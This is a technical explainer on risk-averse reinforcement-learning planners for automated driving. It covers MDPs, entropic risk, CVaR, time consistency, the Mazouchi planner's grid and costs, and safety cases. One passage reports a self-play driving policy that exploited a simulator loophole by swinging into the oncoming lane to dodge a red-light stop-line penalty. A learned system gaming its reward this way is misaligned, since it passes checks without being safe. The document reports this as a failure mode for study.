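# Risk-averse preview-based reinforcement learning for automated driving, and the safety case for learned driving policies

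## What are these controllers, and what is a safety case?

A risk-averse preview-based controller is driving software that uses a car's sensors to look ahead, estimates the danger of each available manoeuvre, and chooses one using a score that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm* (Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares, 2021), a collaboration between Michigan State University and Ford, proposed one for highway driving. These controllers are a type of learned driving policy. A policy is the rule that maps what the car perceives to what it does next, and it is learned when engineers fit its behaviour to data or simulated experience instead of writing it by hand.

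Anyone who wants to put such a controller on a public road has to explain how it works and how the evidence for its safety compares with the evidence for a planner that follows written rules. They also have to explain which safety questions tests and proofs do not settle, even for a controller that passes them all.

### One lane change, layer by layer

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving as a chain of separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 60 m behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. The gap will close in about eleven seconds, and a van is coming up from behind in the left lane.

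Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, such as lorries and vans, each with a position and a velocity, along with the edges of the road. Prediction extends that list a few seconds into the future. For example, a van will probably hold its speed, but it may accelerate, and a good predictor assigns a probability to each.

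Planning comes next. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide it into route, behaviour and trajectory planning. The route planner has already chosen which exit the car will take; the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found no use of reinforcement learning at that level. The behaviour planner decides whether to follow a lorry or pull out. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) groups this kind of choice with overtaking, merging and crossing junctions. Once the behaviour planner has decided to pull out, the trajectory planner computes the path, with a position and a speed for each moment of the next few seconds. Hu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem that minimises a sum of costs, subject to the physics of the car, limits on steering and acceleration, and a ban on entering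 any space that something else occupies. Low-level control then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small errors as they arise.

The risk-averse planner replaces the behaviour layer and the coarse part of trajectory planning, because it outputs a sequence of waypoints. In the first simulated scenario that Mazouchi and colleagues describe, it can only go straight, turn left or turn right. Below the planner, they keep a linear quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law that balances tracking error against steering effort. A predictor supplies the planner with the probability that other vehicles will occupy each patch of road.

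The planner therefore inherits any errors made by perception and prediction. If the predictor has missed the van, a more cautious cost function won't make the planner account for it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the layered design still has a practical benefit, because engineers can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others. Guan and colleagues see the drawback in how the modules connect, since a perception module tuned for detection scores may not provide what the planner needs. According to Hu and colleagues, developers often confine learned methods to the upper layers in field use and keep conventional methods below as a safeguard.

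### States, actions and costs

Most of these planners start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which models step-by-step decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities, and costs or rewards. Some authors minimise costs and others maximise rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. On the motorway, a state can be a cell in a grid laid over the road ahead, with one column per lane and one row per second of travel. At 100 km/h a row is about 28 m long, so ten rows cover 0.28 km. Mazouchi and colleagues, who use this example, give 0.35 km, which would need a speed of 126 km/h.

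The transition probabilities describe what happens after the planner issues an action. "Left" usually puts the car in the left lane within one step, but sometimes the low-level controller needs longer. Mazouchi and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from the controller's success rate, and they hold them fixed while the costs change with the traffic. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. This restricts what the model can take into account. If a van has been weaving for the last ten seconds, the model can't use that information unless the designer includes it in the state.

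Within an MDP, a policy assigns an action to every state. The Q-function gives the total future cost to expect from taking action a in state s and acting by the policy π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ c + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later costs.

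In an invented example, γ is 0.9 and each step behind the lorry costs 1 unit of delay. Under the policy "keep the lane", staying put costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Pulling out costs 1 unit of effort and gets rid of the lorry for good, but in one case in a hundred the van arrives sooner than predicted and the car has to brake hard, at a cost of 500. The Q-value of pulling out is therefore 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6. This is less than 10, so a planner that minimises the average cost pulls out, and would do so until the chance of the bad case reached 1.8%. A risk-averse objective also penalises the spread or the bad tail of outcomes, so the planner would start staying behind the lorry at a lower probability.

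Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for finding a low-cost policy from samples of experience, each of which records a state, the action taken, the resulting cost and the next state. Q-learning does this by estimating the Q-function. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, observe that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, so nearly all of it comes from simulators. Mazouchi and colleagues avoid trial and error on the road in a different way, which requires preview.

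### Preview and uncertainty

Preview is information about the road and traffic ahead that the planner uses before the car gets there. A controller without preview reacts to a bend once the car has begun to drift wide, whereas one with a map or a forward camera can slow down beforehand. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, define a system as having p-step preview if, at each time step, its controller has the current state and the disturbances, such as road curvature, for the current step and the p − 1 steps after it. For linear systems, they prove that the safety a longer preview could still add shrinks exponentially as the preview grows. Most of the safety benefit therefore comes from the first few seconds of preview. Keeping the preview short also limits the computation, which grows quickly with the preview's length.

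The result does not directly apply to traffic, because Liu and Ozay assume that the controller receives measurements of the coming disturbances. A camera can measure a bend in the road, but what the van's driver will do in three seconds can only be forecast. Mazouchi and colleagues count both the measurement and the forecast as preview, and they give the planner eight seconds of preview in one simulated scenario and three in the other.

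Forecasts introduce uncertainty, which machine-learning researchers divide into aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, the ignorance that more data can reduce. Suppose that one van driver in twenty accelerates when a car signals to pull out. Whether a particular driver will do so is aleatoric, because it remains uncertain even if the planner has the odds exactly right. If the developers have recorded only a dozen such encounters, the one-in-twenty figure is also uncertain. That uncertainty is epistemic, and ten thousand more recordings would remove most of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in this distinction with safety requirements.

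The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed, however, because what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge (*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, 2023). The van's driver may already have decided what to do, for example, and a sensor that detected her indicator would let the planner learn some of what it had treated as random. Mazouchi and colleagues class the transition probabilities as aleatoric and the previewed costs as epistemic. The second classification is open to doubt, since the costs depend on what other drivers do next, and some of that stays random however much data is collected. A risk-averse cost computed from a set of probabilities protects against unlucky outcomes under those probabilities, but does not by itself protect against errors in the probabilities.

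### Three things called "learned"

The word "learned" covers at least three designs, and evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

The Mazouchi planner is an online optimiser. When new preview information arrives, or when a separate check finds that the current plan has become infeasible, it generates imagined samples from the previewed costs, solves one optimisation for the Q-values of the stretch of road ahead, and issues a plan. It keeps no data from past driving between plans. To trust it, an engineer needs to know that the optimisation returns the right answer for its inputs, that it does so in time, and that the inputs are right. The engineer can prove the first mathematically and measure the second, but checking the third requires data from real traffic, because the inputs include the predicted movements of other vehicles.

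In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The law firm Bennett Jones reports in Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules are based on the assumption that no system learns inside the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. A planner like this one, which re-solves a fixed problem with new inputs, probably does not learn in that sense, despite the term "reinforcement learning", because its algorithm and settings stay the same. Reusing samples from earlier scenarios to speed up later plans, which Mazouchi and colleagues mention as a possibility but did not pursue, would be closer to learning of that kind.

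A simulation-trained policy is a neural network that learns to drive in simulation before it controls a car on the road. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, trained theirs by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars and learn from the traffic they create. The network receives the car's own state and a list of up to 63 nearby objects and 200 pieces of road, rather than camera images, and it outputs steering and acceleration. One version trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, with rewards for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and crossing the stop line at a red light.

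A policy can fail when its training world differs from the real one. The Tartu team inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in CARLA, another simulator, and attributed about 84% to the two simulators defining a violation differently. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which drew the stop line only across the lane entering the junction. The car swung into the oncoming lane and went round the line without a penalty. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that policies trained only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that do not work with human drivers. A good score in the training simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform on the road. The policy needs closed-loop tests, in which its actions change what happens next, with human-like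 traffic and in a world its developers did not use for training.

An end-to-end network is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or even steering commands. Guan and colleagues rightly complain that the term has become overloaded. Many current systems still build an internal map or a list of objects, and count as end-to-end because their developers train those parts together towards the final plan. The safety evidence has to cover perception and planning together, because the network can misread a shadow and swerve, and there is no clean interface between the two at which to catch the error. A popular shortcut is to compare the network's trajectory with a human driver's in a recording. Guan and colleagues consider that weak evidence, because in a recording the network never has to recover from its own mistakes.

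Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a pure end-to-end network as a black-box risk. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is a safety filter, a component that checks a proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a safety condition. Waymo says the layer is itself partly AI, so a safety case also needs evidence that the layer works.

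The designs can also be combined. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), a policy trained by self-play in simulation teaches an end-to-end network. A safety case for that network has to address both loopholes in the teacher's rewards and the network's own perception errors.

### Rules, and the case for safety

A rule-based planner chooses actions using hand-written rules and formulas. For the lane change, a rule might be to pull out if the lorry is less than three seconds ahead, the gap in the left lane exceeds 50 m, and the van would not have to brake harder than 2 m/s². An engineer can read such a rule, argue about the 50 m, and sometimes prove what follows from it. The usual complaint, which Hu and colleagues repeat, is that nobody can write rules for every situation. The distinction between rule-based and learned planners is not sharp. In the Mazouchi planner, people set the penalties for entering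 a risky cell and the thresholds that make a cell risky, and those numbers control much of what rules control in a rule-based planner.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. This definition is close to the one in *safety case* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body. The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, include the roads, speeds and weather for which the maker built the system. Suppose a maker claims that its car will not pull out into the path of another vehicle on dry motorways at up to 100 km/h. The maker has to divide that claim into parts that someone can check: that perception detects a fast van far enough back, that the predictor's probabilities match what van drivers do, that the planner responds properly to those probabilities, and that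 the system responds sensibly when one of these fails. Each part needs its own evidence, such as a proof, a simulation, a track test or a record of driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the new UN regulation also takes this approach and makes the manufacturer responsible for demonstrating safety. If the maker later wants the car to drive in snow, or replaces the rule-based planner with a learned one, it has to check which parts of the argument still hold.

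## What does it mean for a driving controller to be risk-averse?

A driving controller is risk-averse if it accepts a higher average cost in return for less exposure to bad outcomes. Its risk measure determines how much higher that average can be and which outcomes count as bad. This formula turns the whole spread of possible costs into one number, and the controller picks the manoeuvre with the lowest number. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) look for sensible measures between considering only the average, which few passengers would accept as protection against crashes, and considering only the worst case, which would keep the car parked.

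### Five scores for one overtake

Suppose that staying in lane behind a lorry always costs 10 units. Overtaking has a 0.999 probability of costing 4 units and a 0.001 probability of causing a crash, which costs 1,000 units. These figures are invented, and the scores that follow are calculated from them. Let C be the cost of the manoeuvre.

The expected cost, E[C], weights each possible cost by its probability. For overtaking it is 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 5.0, so the controller overtakes. Expected cost does not measure how widely the possible costs are spread, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units adds the same amount as a certain loss of 1 unit.

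The mean-variance cost adds a penalty for spread:

E[C] + (α/2) Var[C]

Var[C] is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and α is its weight. Overtaking has a variance of 991. With α at 0.01 the score is 9.95, so the controller still chooses to overtake, though only narrowly. But variance penalises unusually good outcomes as well as unusually bad ones. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely situations, in which one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a variance weight of 1, the second has the lower score, 3.44 against 3.75, so a mean-variance robot chooses it even though it is never better.

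Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability no greater than β:

VaR_β[C] = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ β }

At a level of 1%, the VaR of overtaking is 4, because crashes are rarer than 1%. It would still be 4 if the loss from a crash were a billion units, since VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. In this example, using VaR is less cautious than using the plain average.

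Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst fraction β of cases:

CVaR_β[C] = (1/β) ∫₀^β VaR_u[C] du

The worst 1% of overtakes consists of the 0.1% that end in a crash and another 0.9% that go smoothly. The average over that 1% is (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 4) / 0.01 = 103.6, so the controller stays in its lane. CVaR leaves out the other 99% of cases, so two manoeuvres can score the same even if one is usually much slower. The choice of level can also change the decision. Over the worst 20% of cases, overtaking scores 9.0, and the controller goes back to overtaking.

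Entropic risk takes every outcome into account, but not equally:

(1/α) log E[exp(αC)]

The exponential inflates large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. With α at 0.01, a smooth overtake contributes exp(0.04), about 1.04, and a crash contributes exp(10), about 22,026. The weighted average is 23.1 and the score is about 314, so the controller does not overtake. A weakness of entropic risk is its dependence on the scale of the costs, which means a change of units can change how the car drives. If an engineer doubles every cost but keeps α at 0.01, the score rises from 314 to 1,309 rather than doubling to 628.

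The last column of the table gives the highest crash probability at which each controller would still overtake, with the other costs unchanged.

| Measure | Score for overtaking | Choice | Crashes tolerated per million overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5.0 | Overtake | about 6,000 |
| Mean-variance, α = 0.01 | 9.95 | Overtake | about 1,000 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 4 | Overtake | 10,000 |
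| CVaR, worst 1% | 103.6 | Stay | about 60 |
| Entropic risk, α = 0.01 | 314 | Stay | about 3 |

### When "mean plus variance" fails

The mean-variance cost approximates entropic risk well when α is small, but what counts as small depends on the costs. This is why the same α can give a mean-variance cost of 9.95 and an entropic risk of 314. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) derives the approximation by expanding entropic risk as a power series in α and dropping every term after the variance. Mazouchi and colleagues, whose planner minimises entropic risk, explain their objective in the same way.

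In the overtaking example, the variance term adds 5.0 to the mean. The next term, which measures how lopsided the costs are, would add 16.4, and the one after that 40.7. Including more terms does not fix the approximation, because for these costs the series does not converge when α exceeds about 0.0076.

Multiplying α by the cost of a crash is a useful check on the approximation. At α = 0.0001 the product is 0.1, and both formulas give 5.05. At α = 0.001 the product is 1, and the exact score is 5.71 while the approximate score is 5.49. At α = 0.01 the product is 10, and the approximate score is too low by a factor of more than thirty.

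The error changes the car's decisions. Exact entropic risk keeps the car in its lane for any α above about 0.003, but the approximation does so only above 0.0101. An engineer who chose α by treating it as a weight on variance would get a far more cautious car than intended. The approximation is worst when the bad outcome is rare and very severe, which is the situation that leads people to use a risk measure.

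### The whole trip or each step

A drive involves thousands of decisions, so the designer also has to choose where to apply the measure. Static risk applies it once, to the discounted cost of the whole trip:

ρ(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Here ρ is the risk measure, c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps, and γ is the discount factor. Recursive risk applies the measure at every step, to the value V of whichever state comes next:

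V(s) = c + γ ρ(V(s′))

The static and recursive versions agree if ρ is a plain average, but differ for most other measures. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) shows this with travel times. With probability 0.9, traffic is normal and a route takes 10 units of time. With probability 0.1, the road is busy and the time is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80. The static CVaR, which averages the worst half of all cases, is 18. The recursive version first averages the worst half within each traffic condition, which gives 10 and 65. It then averages the worst half of cases again, using those two values and their probabilities, which gives 21.

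The recursive score is higher because it assumes a bad outcome within traffic that it already assumes to be bad. This effect grows with every step. A planner that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes at each of five steps can end up preparing for a sequence of events with a probability of one in 100,000. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, object that such policies are harder to interpret and often too conservative.

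*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) points out that static risk can let a controller enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control. For example, a car might tailgate for ten seconds because the rest of the trip was low-risk. The recursive form therefore seems a better fit for driving, although its score does not correspond to anything an engineer could measure over a fleet of completed trips.

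Static risk is also harder to compute. Under static CVaR, the best action can depend on the cost the car has already accumulated, which can't be determined from the current traffic alone. Muni and colleagues use an established remedy, adding a running total of the cost to the state. Some researchers have tried to break static CVaR into steps without this total, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the resulting policies can be suboptimal.

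Entropic risk avoids this problem if there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the planner can work backwards one step at a time and still get the exact score for the whole trip. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that no other non-linear measure of the total return has this property, which probably explains much of its popularity among control engineers.

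### What discounting does to the plan

A planner is time-consistent if, when it solves the problem again later, the remainder of its original plan is still the best one. Static entropic risk loses this property once γ falls below 1. To see why, let G be the cost from the next step onwards, so that the total is c + γG. The entropic risk of the discounted part is

(1/α) log E[exp(αγG)] = γ × (1/(αγ)) log E[exp(αγG)]

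The right-hand side is γ times the entropic risk of G, with a risk factor of αγ in place of α. The exact recursion therefore uses a risk factor of αγ at the next step, αγ² at the step after that, and so on. *RASR* (2022) proves that a planner using these shrinking factors optimises the static objective. However, the planner becomes less risk-averse about later steps, so over an infinite horizon there may be no fixed rule from states to actions that is optimal throughout.

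The lorry example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that α is 0.01, γ is 0.9, and the car has one chance to overtake. If the chance comes now, the car stays in its lane. If it comes twelve steps from now, the planner evaluates it with a factor of 0.01 × 0.9¹², or 0.0028. This is just below the switching point of about 0.003, so the plan is to overtake. Twelve steps later, the planner solves the problem again with α = 0.01, and the new plan is to stay in the lane. The traffic has moved exactly as predicted, but the car may already have closed up on the lorry to prepare for overtaking.

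Osogami gives a simpler example that uses payments instead of traffic. Bill X is $1,000, due in one year with probability 0.3. Bill Y is $2,000, due in two years with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.92 a year and α is 0.001. Today Y has the lower entropic risk, at about 367 against 373. Just before the first year is up, with no new information about either bill, X has the lower risk, at about 415 against 425. A decision-maker who uses the plain average prefers Y on both dates.

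Static and recursive entropic risk can also lead to different policies from the start. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider a repeated choice between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a better average. The best static policy takes the safer gamble once and the riskier one every time after that, while the best recursive policy always takes the safer one.

One option is to carry the shrinking factor through the whole trip without resetting it. This makes the plan consistent, but the car becomes less risk-averse the longer it drives, which would be hard to defend to a regulator. Another option is to stop discounting. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that a fixed policy can optimise the entropic risk of an undiscounted total if the process is transient, which means roughly that every trip eventually ends. Car journeys end, so this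 option deserves more attention than it gets in driving research.

The remaining option is recursive entropic risk, which keeps both the discount and a constant α:

V(s) = c + (γ/α) log E[exp(αV(s′))]

Mortensen and Talebi show that a fixed optimal policy exists for this objective, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) relies on the same fact to study learning from previously collected data. The drawback is the amount of data needed. Mortensen and Talebi study how many simulated transitions a learner needs if it does not know the transition probabilities. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the worst-case number contains the factor exp(α/(1 − γ)) for any algorithm. For a plain average, the corresponding factor is 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 when γ is 0.9.

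With γ at 0.9, the exponential is about 22,000 for a risk factor α of 1 and about 485 million for an α of 2. If an engineer rescaled the overtaking costs so that a crash had a cost of 1, an α of 0.01 would become 10, and the exponent would be 100. This is a worst case, and it does not apply to a planner that already knows its transition probabilities.

Even for a single overtake, the score is hard to estimate because the one-in-a-thousand crash supplies about 95% of the average inside the logarithm. If a planner simulates 500 overtakes, there is a 61% chance that none ends in a crash, and it then estimates the score as 4. If exactly one ends in a crash, the estimate is 381.

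### Who sets the level of caution?

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might incur. The risk measure determines the size of the deposit, so the agency would choose a measure that reflects its attitude to risk. They borrow the idea from finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market-risk guidelines in 2014. They also suggest learning the measure from how people assess risk in the same setting. In research planners, however, the people who write the cost function usually choose α as well.

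Outsiders can debate a CVaR level because "the worst 1% of overtakes" has a plain meaning, whereas an α of 0.01 does not. Marthe and colleagues acknowledge that α is hard to set, so they compute the optimal policy for every value of it. The optimal policy changes only at a finite number of breakpoints, which leaves a finite list of policies to compare on more familiar grounds, such as the probability of a very bad outcome. The overtaking example has one breakpoint, near 0.003, so the car would follow the same policy whether α was 0.01 or 0.1.

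We also can't judge α apart from the costs. A controller that minimises the plain average would also stay in its lane if its designers set the cost of a crash above about 6,000 units. It would need a crash cost of roughly two million to tolerate as few crashes as the entropic controller in the table. Majumdar and Pavone fairly warn that reshaping the cost function to get cautious behaviour can turn into "cost function hacking", and adjusting α until the car looks careful is much the same thing.

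### Why this is not a bound on crash probability

A safety engineer may want a simpler guarantee, called a chance constraint, such as that the probability of a crash during any overtake is below ten in a million. A risk-averse objective does not provide this guarantee because it trades crashes off against other goals, even when it penalizes crashes heavily.

Suppose that the lorry slows down and the penalty for staying behind it rises from 10 to 100. The entropic controller with α = 0.01 will now overtake at a risk of up to about 76 crashes per million overtakes, instead of 3. The larger delay penalty alone raises this limit about 26-fold, since the risk factor and the crash penalty are unchanged. Under a chance constraint, the limit would stay at ten per million and the car would wait. However, a chance constraint treats a scraped bumper and a head-on collision equally if both qualify as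 crashes. A designer could reasonably put a chance constraint on crashes and use a risk measure for everything else.

Entropic risk does imply a kind of ceiling. If R is the entropic risk of a manoeuvre and T is any cost threshold, a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, gives

P(C ≥ T) ≤ exp(α(R − T))

For the overtake, with R at 314 and T at the crash cost of 1,000, the ceiling on the crash probability is 0.00105, close to the true value of 0.001. With α at 0.001, however, the ceiling is 0.37, which is useless. Discounting further weakens the link between R and crash probability. With γ at 0.9, a crash twenty steps ahead adds 122 units to the total instead of 1,000, far below the threshold meant to identify crashes.

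Some risk measures also offer limited protection against errors in the probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone explain that CVaR equals the highest average cost over a set of probability distributions. For the worst 1%, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 100. Raising the crash probability from 0.001 to 0.1 gives an average cost of 103.6, the same score as before. A controller that uses this CVaR therefore allows for a predictor that underestimates the crash probability by a factor of 100. It does not allow for a van that the predictor has missed, because the predicted probability of hitting that van is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 100.

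## How does the risk-averse preview-based planner work?

The planner of Mazouchi and colleagues (journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology*, July 2023) repeatedly lays a grid over the road ahead, gives each cell a cost based on the predicted traffic, solves one optimisation for the best action in every cell, and passes the resulting waypoints to a steering controller. While the car follows the waypoints, a separate unit keeps checking whether the plan is still feasible.

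### The road as a grid

The first simulated problem is a three-lane highway, 22 m wide. The planner divides its eight seconds of preview into 39 steps of about 0.2 s. At 16.75 m/s (60 km/h), the car travels about 3.5 m in each step, which sets the length of a grid cell. Each cell is 2 m wide, so the grid is 11 cells across and 39 cells long, or 429 cells in total. The car can go straight on, left or right, and all three actions move it forward. It cannot brake, because Mazouchi and colleagues hold every vehicle's speed constant for simplicity.

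Because the car always advances one cell per step, each row of cells represents a time as well as a place. The car reaches the twentieth row about four seconds from now, so the costs in that row should depend on where the other vehicles will be then. This lets a fixed grid represent moving traffic. If the car braked, it would reach each row later than the time used to set that row's costs, and the planner would need a new grid.

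Each cell has one of six labels. The costs in the table are the ones that Mazouchi and colleagues list for this problem.

| Label | Meaning | Cost of entering |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car can still avoid every crash | 0 |
| Low-risk | An emergency controller can avoid a crash, but may have to brake hard or swerve | Random, at most 10 |
| High-risk | There is a significant chance that the emergency controller cannot avoid a crash | Random, at most 10,000 |
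| Unsafe | An obstacle occupies the cell, or a crash will follow whatever the car does | 10,000 |
| Terminal goal | The plan should end here | A large reward |
| Current position | The car is here now | None |

A full description of the road would give each of its 429 cells one of six labels. That allows 6⁴²⁹ descriptions, roughly 10³³⁴, which is too many for any planner to search. Mazouchi and colleagues therefore treat the changing road as a series of small MDPs. Within each one, the labels stay fixed and the state is just the cell the car is in, which leaves 429 states. When the traffic changes, the costs change and the planner moves to the next MDP. They call these MDPs "imaginary" because the costs come from a forecast, which may be wrong.

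### From traffic to costs

The risk assessment unit produces the labels and the costs, starting from the traffic predictor's occupancy probability for each cell. Mazouchi and colleagues point to existing predictors, from hand-written heuristics to neural networks, instead of building one. The forecast can be as simple as the probabilities of a few manoeuvres. For example, if one van driver in twenty accelerates, the cells that only an accelerating van would reach have a 5% chance of being occupied when the car arrives.

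The car must also avoid some empty cells, because they are just as dangerous as full ones. A car doing 100 km/h needs about 48 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it is 10 m behind a stationary lorry and has no room to steer round it, it will crash even though nothing else is in its cell. The unit finds such cells by reachability analysis, which computes where a vehicle can get to from its present position within its physical limits. The stochastic version used here takes in the lane boundaries and the limits of the car's stability, and calculates the probability of a safety violation from each cell. The unit then labels the cell by comparing that probability with thresholds that the designers set in advance.

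The last stage converts labels into costs. Mazouchi and colleagues call these numbers rewards, but the planner minimises their total, so they work as costs. Entering a high-risk or low-risk cell has a random cost x, which follows a truncated exponential distribution:

f(x) = exp(−x/σ) / (σ (1 − exp(−τ/σ))), for 0 < x < τ

The scale σ sets the typical cost, and the ceiling τ sets the largest possible cost. Small costs are the most likely, and the probability falls quickly as the cost rises.

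Under the settings listed for the simulation, high-risk and low-risk cells have nearly the same cost distribution. High-risk cells have a ceiling of 10,000 and low-risk cells a ceiling of 10, but the scale σ is 1 for both. An exponential distribution with a scale of 1 exceeds 10 only about once in 22,000 draws, so the higher ceiling has little effect. Both kinds of cell have an average cost of about 1 and an entropic risk of about 1.1 for α = 0.2. To make the planner avoid high-risk cells more strongly than low-risk ones, a designer would have to raise σ for the high-risk cells.

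The penalty for unsafe cells is fixed and far larger. Mazouchi and colleagues support this choice by citing Massiani and colleagues, who found in their work on "safe value functions" that a big enough penalty lets a learner find the best solution to the original task safely.

### The objective and one cell by hand

The planner's stated objective is the entropic risk of the discounted total cost from the car's current cell. To minimise it, the planner needs a Q-function, which it defines by a recursion:

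Q(s, a) = g(s, a) + (1/α) log E[exp(αγ min Q(s′, a′))]

Here g(s, a) is the previewed cost of taking action a in cell s, E is the average over the possible next cells s′, and the minimum is over the next action a′. In each cell, the planner takes the action with the lowest Q-value. The recursion uses the same α at every step, so it computes recursive entropic risk, although the stated objective is static entropic risk.

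An invented example shows what the recursion does. From one cell, going straight leads with probability 0.9 to a cell where the remaining cost is 0, and with probability 0.1 to a cell where it is 10. Turning left leads for certain to a cell where the remaining cost is 2. Neither action has a cost of its own. With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, the value of α in the simulation, the Q-values are:

Q(straight) = 5 × log(0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(2)) = 5 × log(1.639) = 2.47

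Q(left) = 5 × log(exp(0.4)) = 2

The planner turns left. A planner that used the plain average would go straight, since the average cost of going straight is only 1. Other ways of scoring the same cell give different results:

| Score | Straight | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, γ = 1 | 1 | 2 | Straight |
| Mean-variance approximation, γ = 1 | 1.9 | 2 | Straight |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 2.47 | 2 | Left |
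| Entropic risk, γ = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Straight |

The mean-variance row is based on the approximation that Mazouchi and colleagues use to explain their objective, and it leads to the opposite choice even in this mild example. The last row uses the discount factor from their simulation. Discounting shrinks the bad outcome before the exponential magnifies it, so the planner goes back to driving straight on.

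The order of the averaging also matters, and versions of the paper differ on it. The formula in one version averages the values of the next cells before applying the exponential. For this cell that gives 5 × log(exp(0.2 × 1)) = 1, the plain average, so the planner would no longer be averse to the risk of landing in the high-cost cell. The proofs in another version apply the exponential first, as the recursion above does, and an engineer building the planner would need to use that order.

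### One optimisation for the whole grid

The recursion defines each Q-value in terms of others. A common way to solve it is to start from a guess and apply the recursion repeatedly until the values settle. Mazouchi and colleagues solve for all the values at once instead:

maximise Σ c(s, a) Q(s, a)

subject to Q(s, a) ≤ g(s, a) + (1/α) log E[exp(αγ Q(s′, a′))] for every s, a and a′

The numbers c(s, a) are positive weights. The constraints are called Bellman inequalities, after the equation from which they come.

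Maximising a cost works here because the inequalities limit how high each value can go. In the cell above, they cap Q(straight) at 2.47 and Q(left) at 2, and the maximisation raises both values to their caps. If driving forward from the cell just before it is certain to lead to this cell and costs nothing, Q(forward) has one inequality for each next action, so it can be at most 2.47 and also at most 2. The maximisation therefore sets it to 2, the cost of the better choice. Separate inequalities replace the minimum in the recursion because they are easier for a solver to handle.

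The general argument requires that raising the Q-values on the right-hand side never lowers the result, and that applying the recursion repeatedly always leads to the same solution. Mazouchi and colleagues offer proofs of both properties. If both hold, any set of values that satisfies the inequalities is at or below the true Q-function. The true Q-function satisfies them too, so it is the largest solution, and the maximisation finds it.

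The first simulated problem has 429 cells and three actions, which give 1,287 unknown Q-values. Each combination of a cell, an action and a next action adds one inequality constraint, for a total of 429 × 3 × 3 = 3,861. The logarithm and exponential in entropic risk make these constraints non-linear. With a plain average instead, the problem would be a routine linear program of modest size. Mazouchi and colleagues describe the non-linear problem as a convex program, a kind of problem for which standard software can reliably find the best solution.

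Once the planner has the Q-values, it picks the action with the lowest Q-value in the current cell, then does the same in the cell where that action should lead, and so on to the end of the grid. This produces a sequence of up to 39 actions, each with a waypoint.

### Samples without driving

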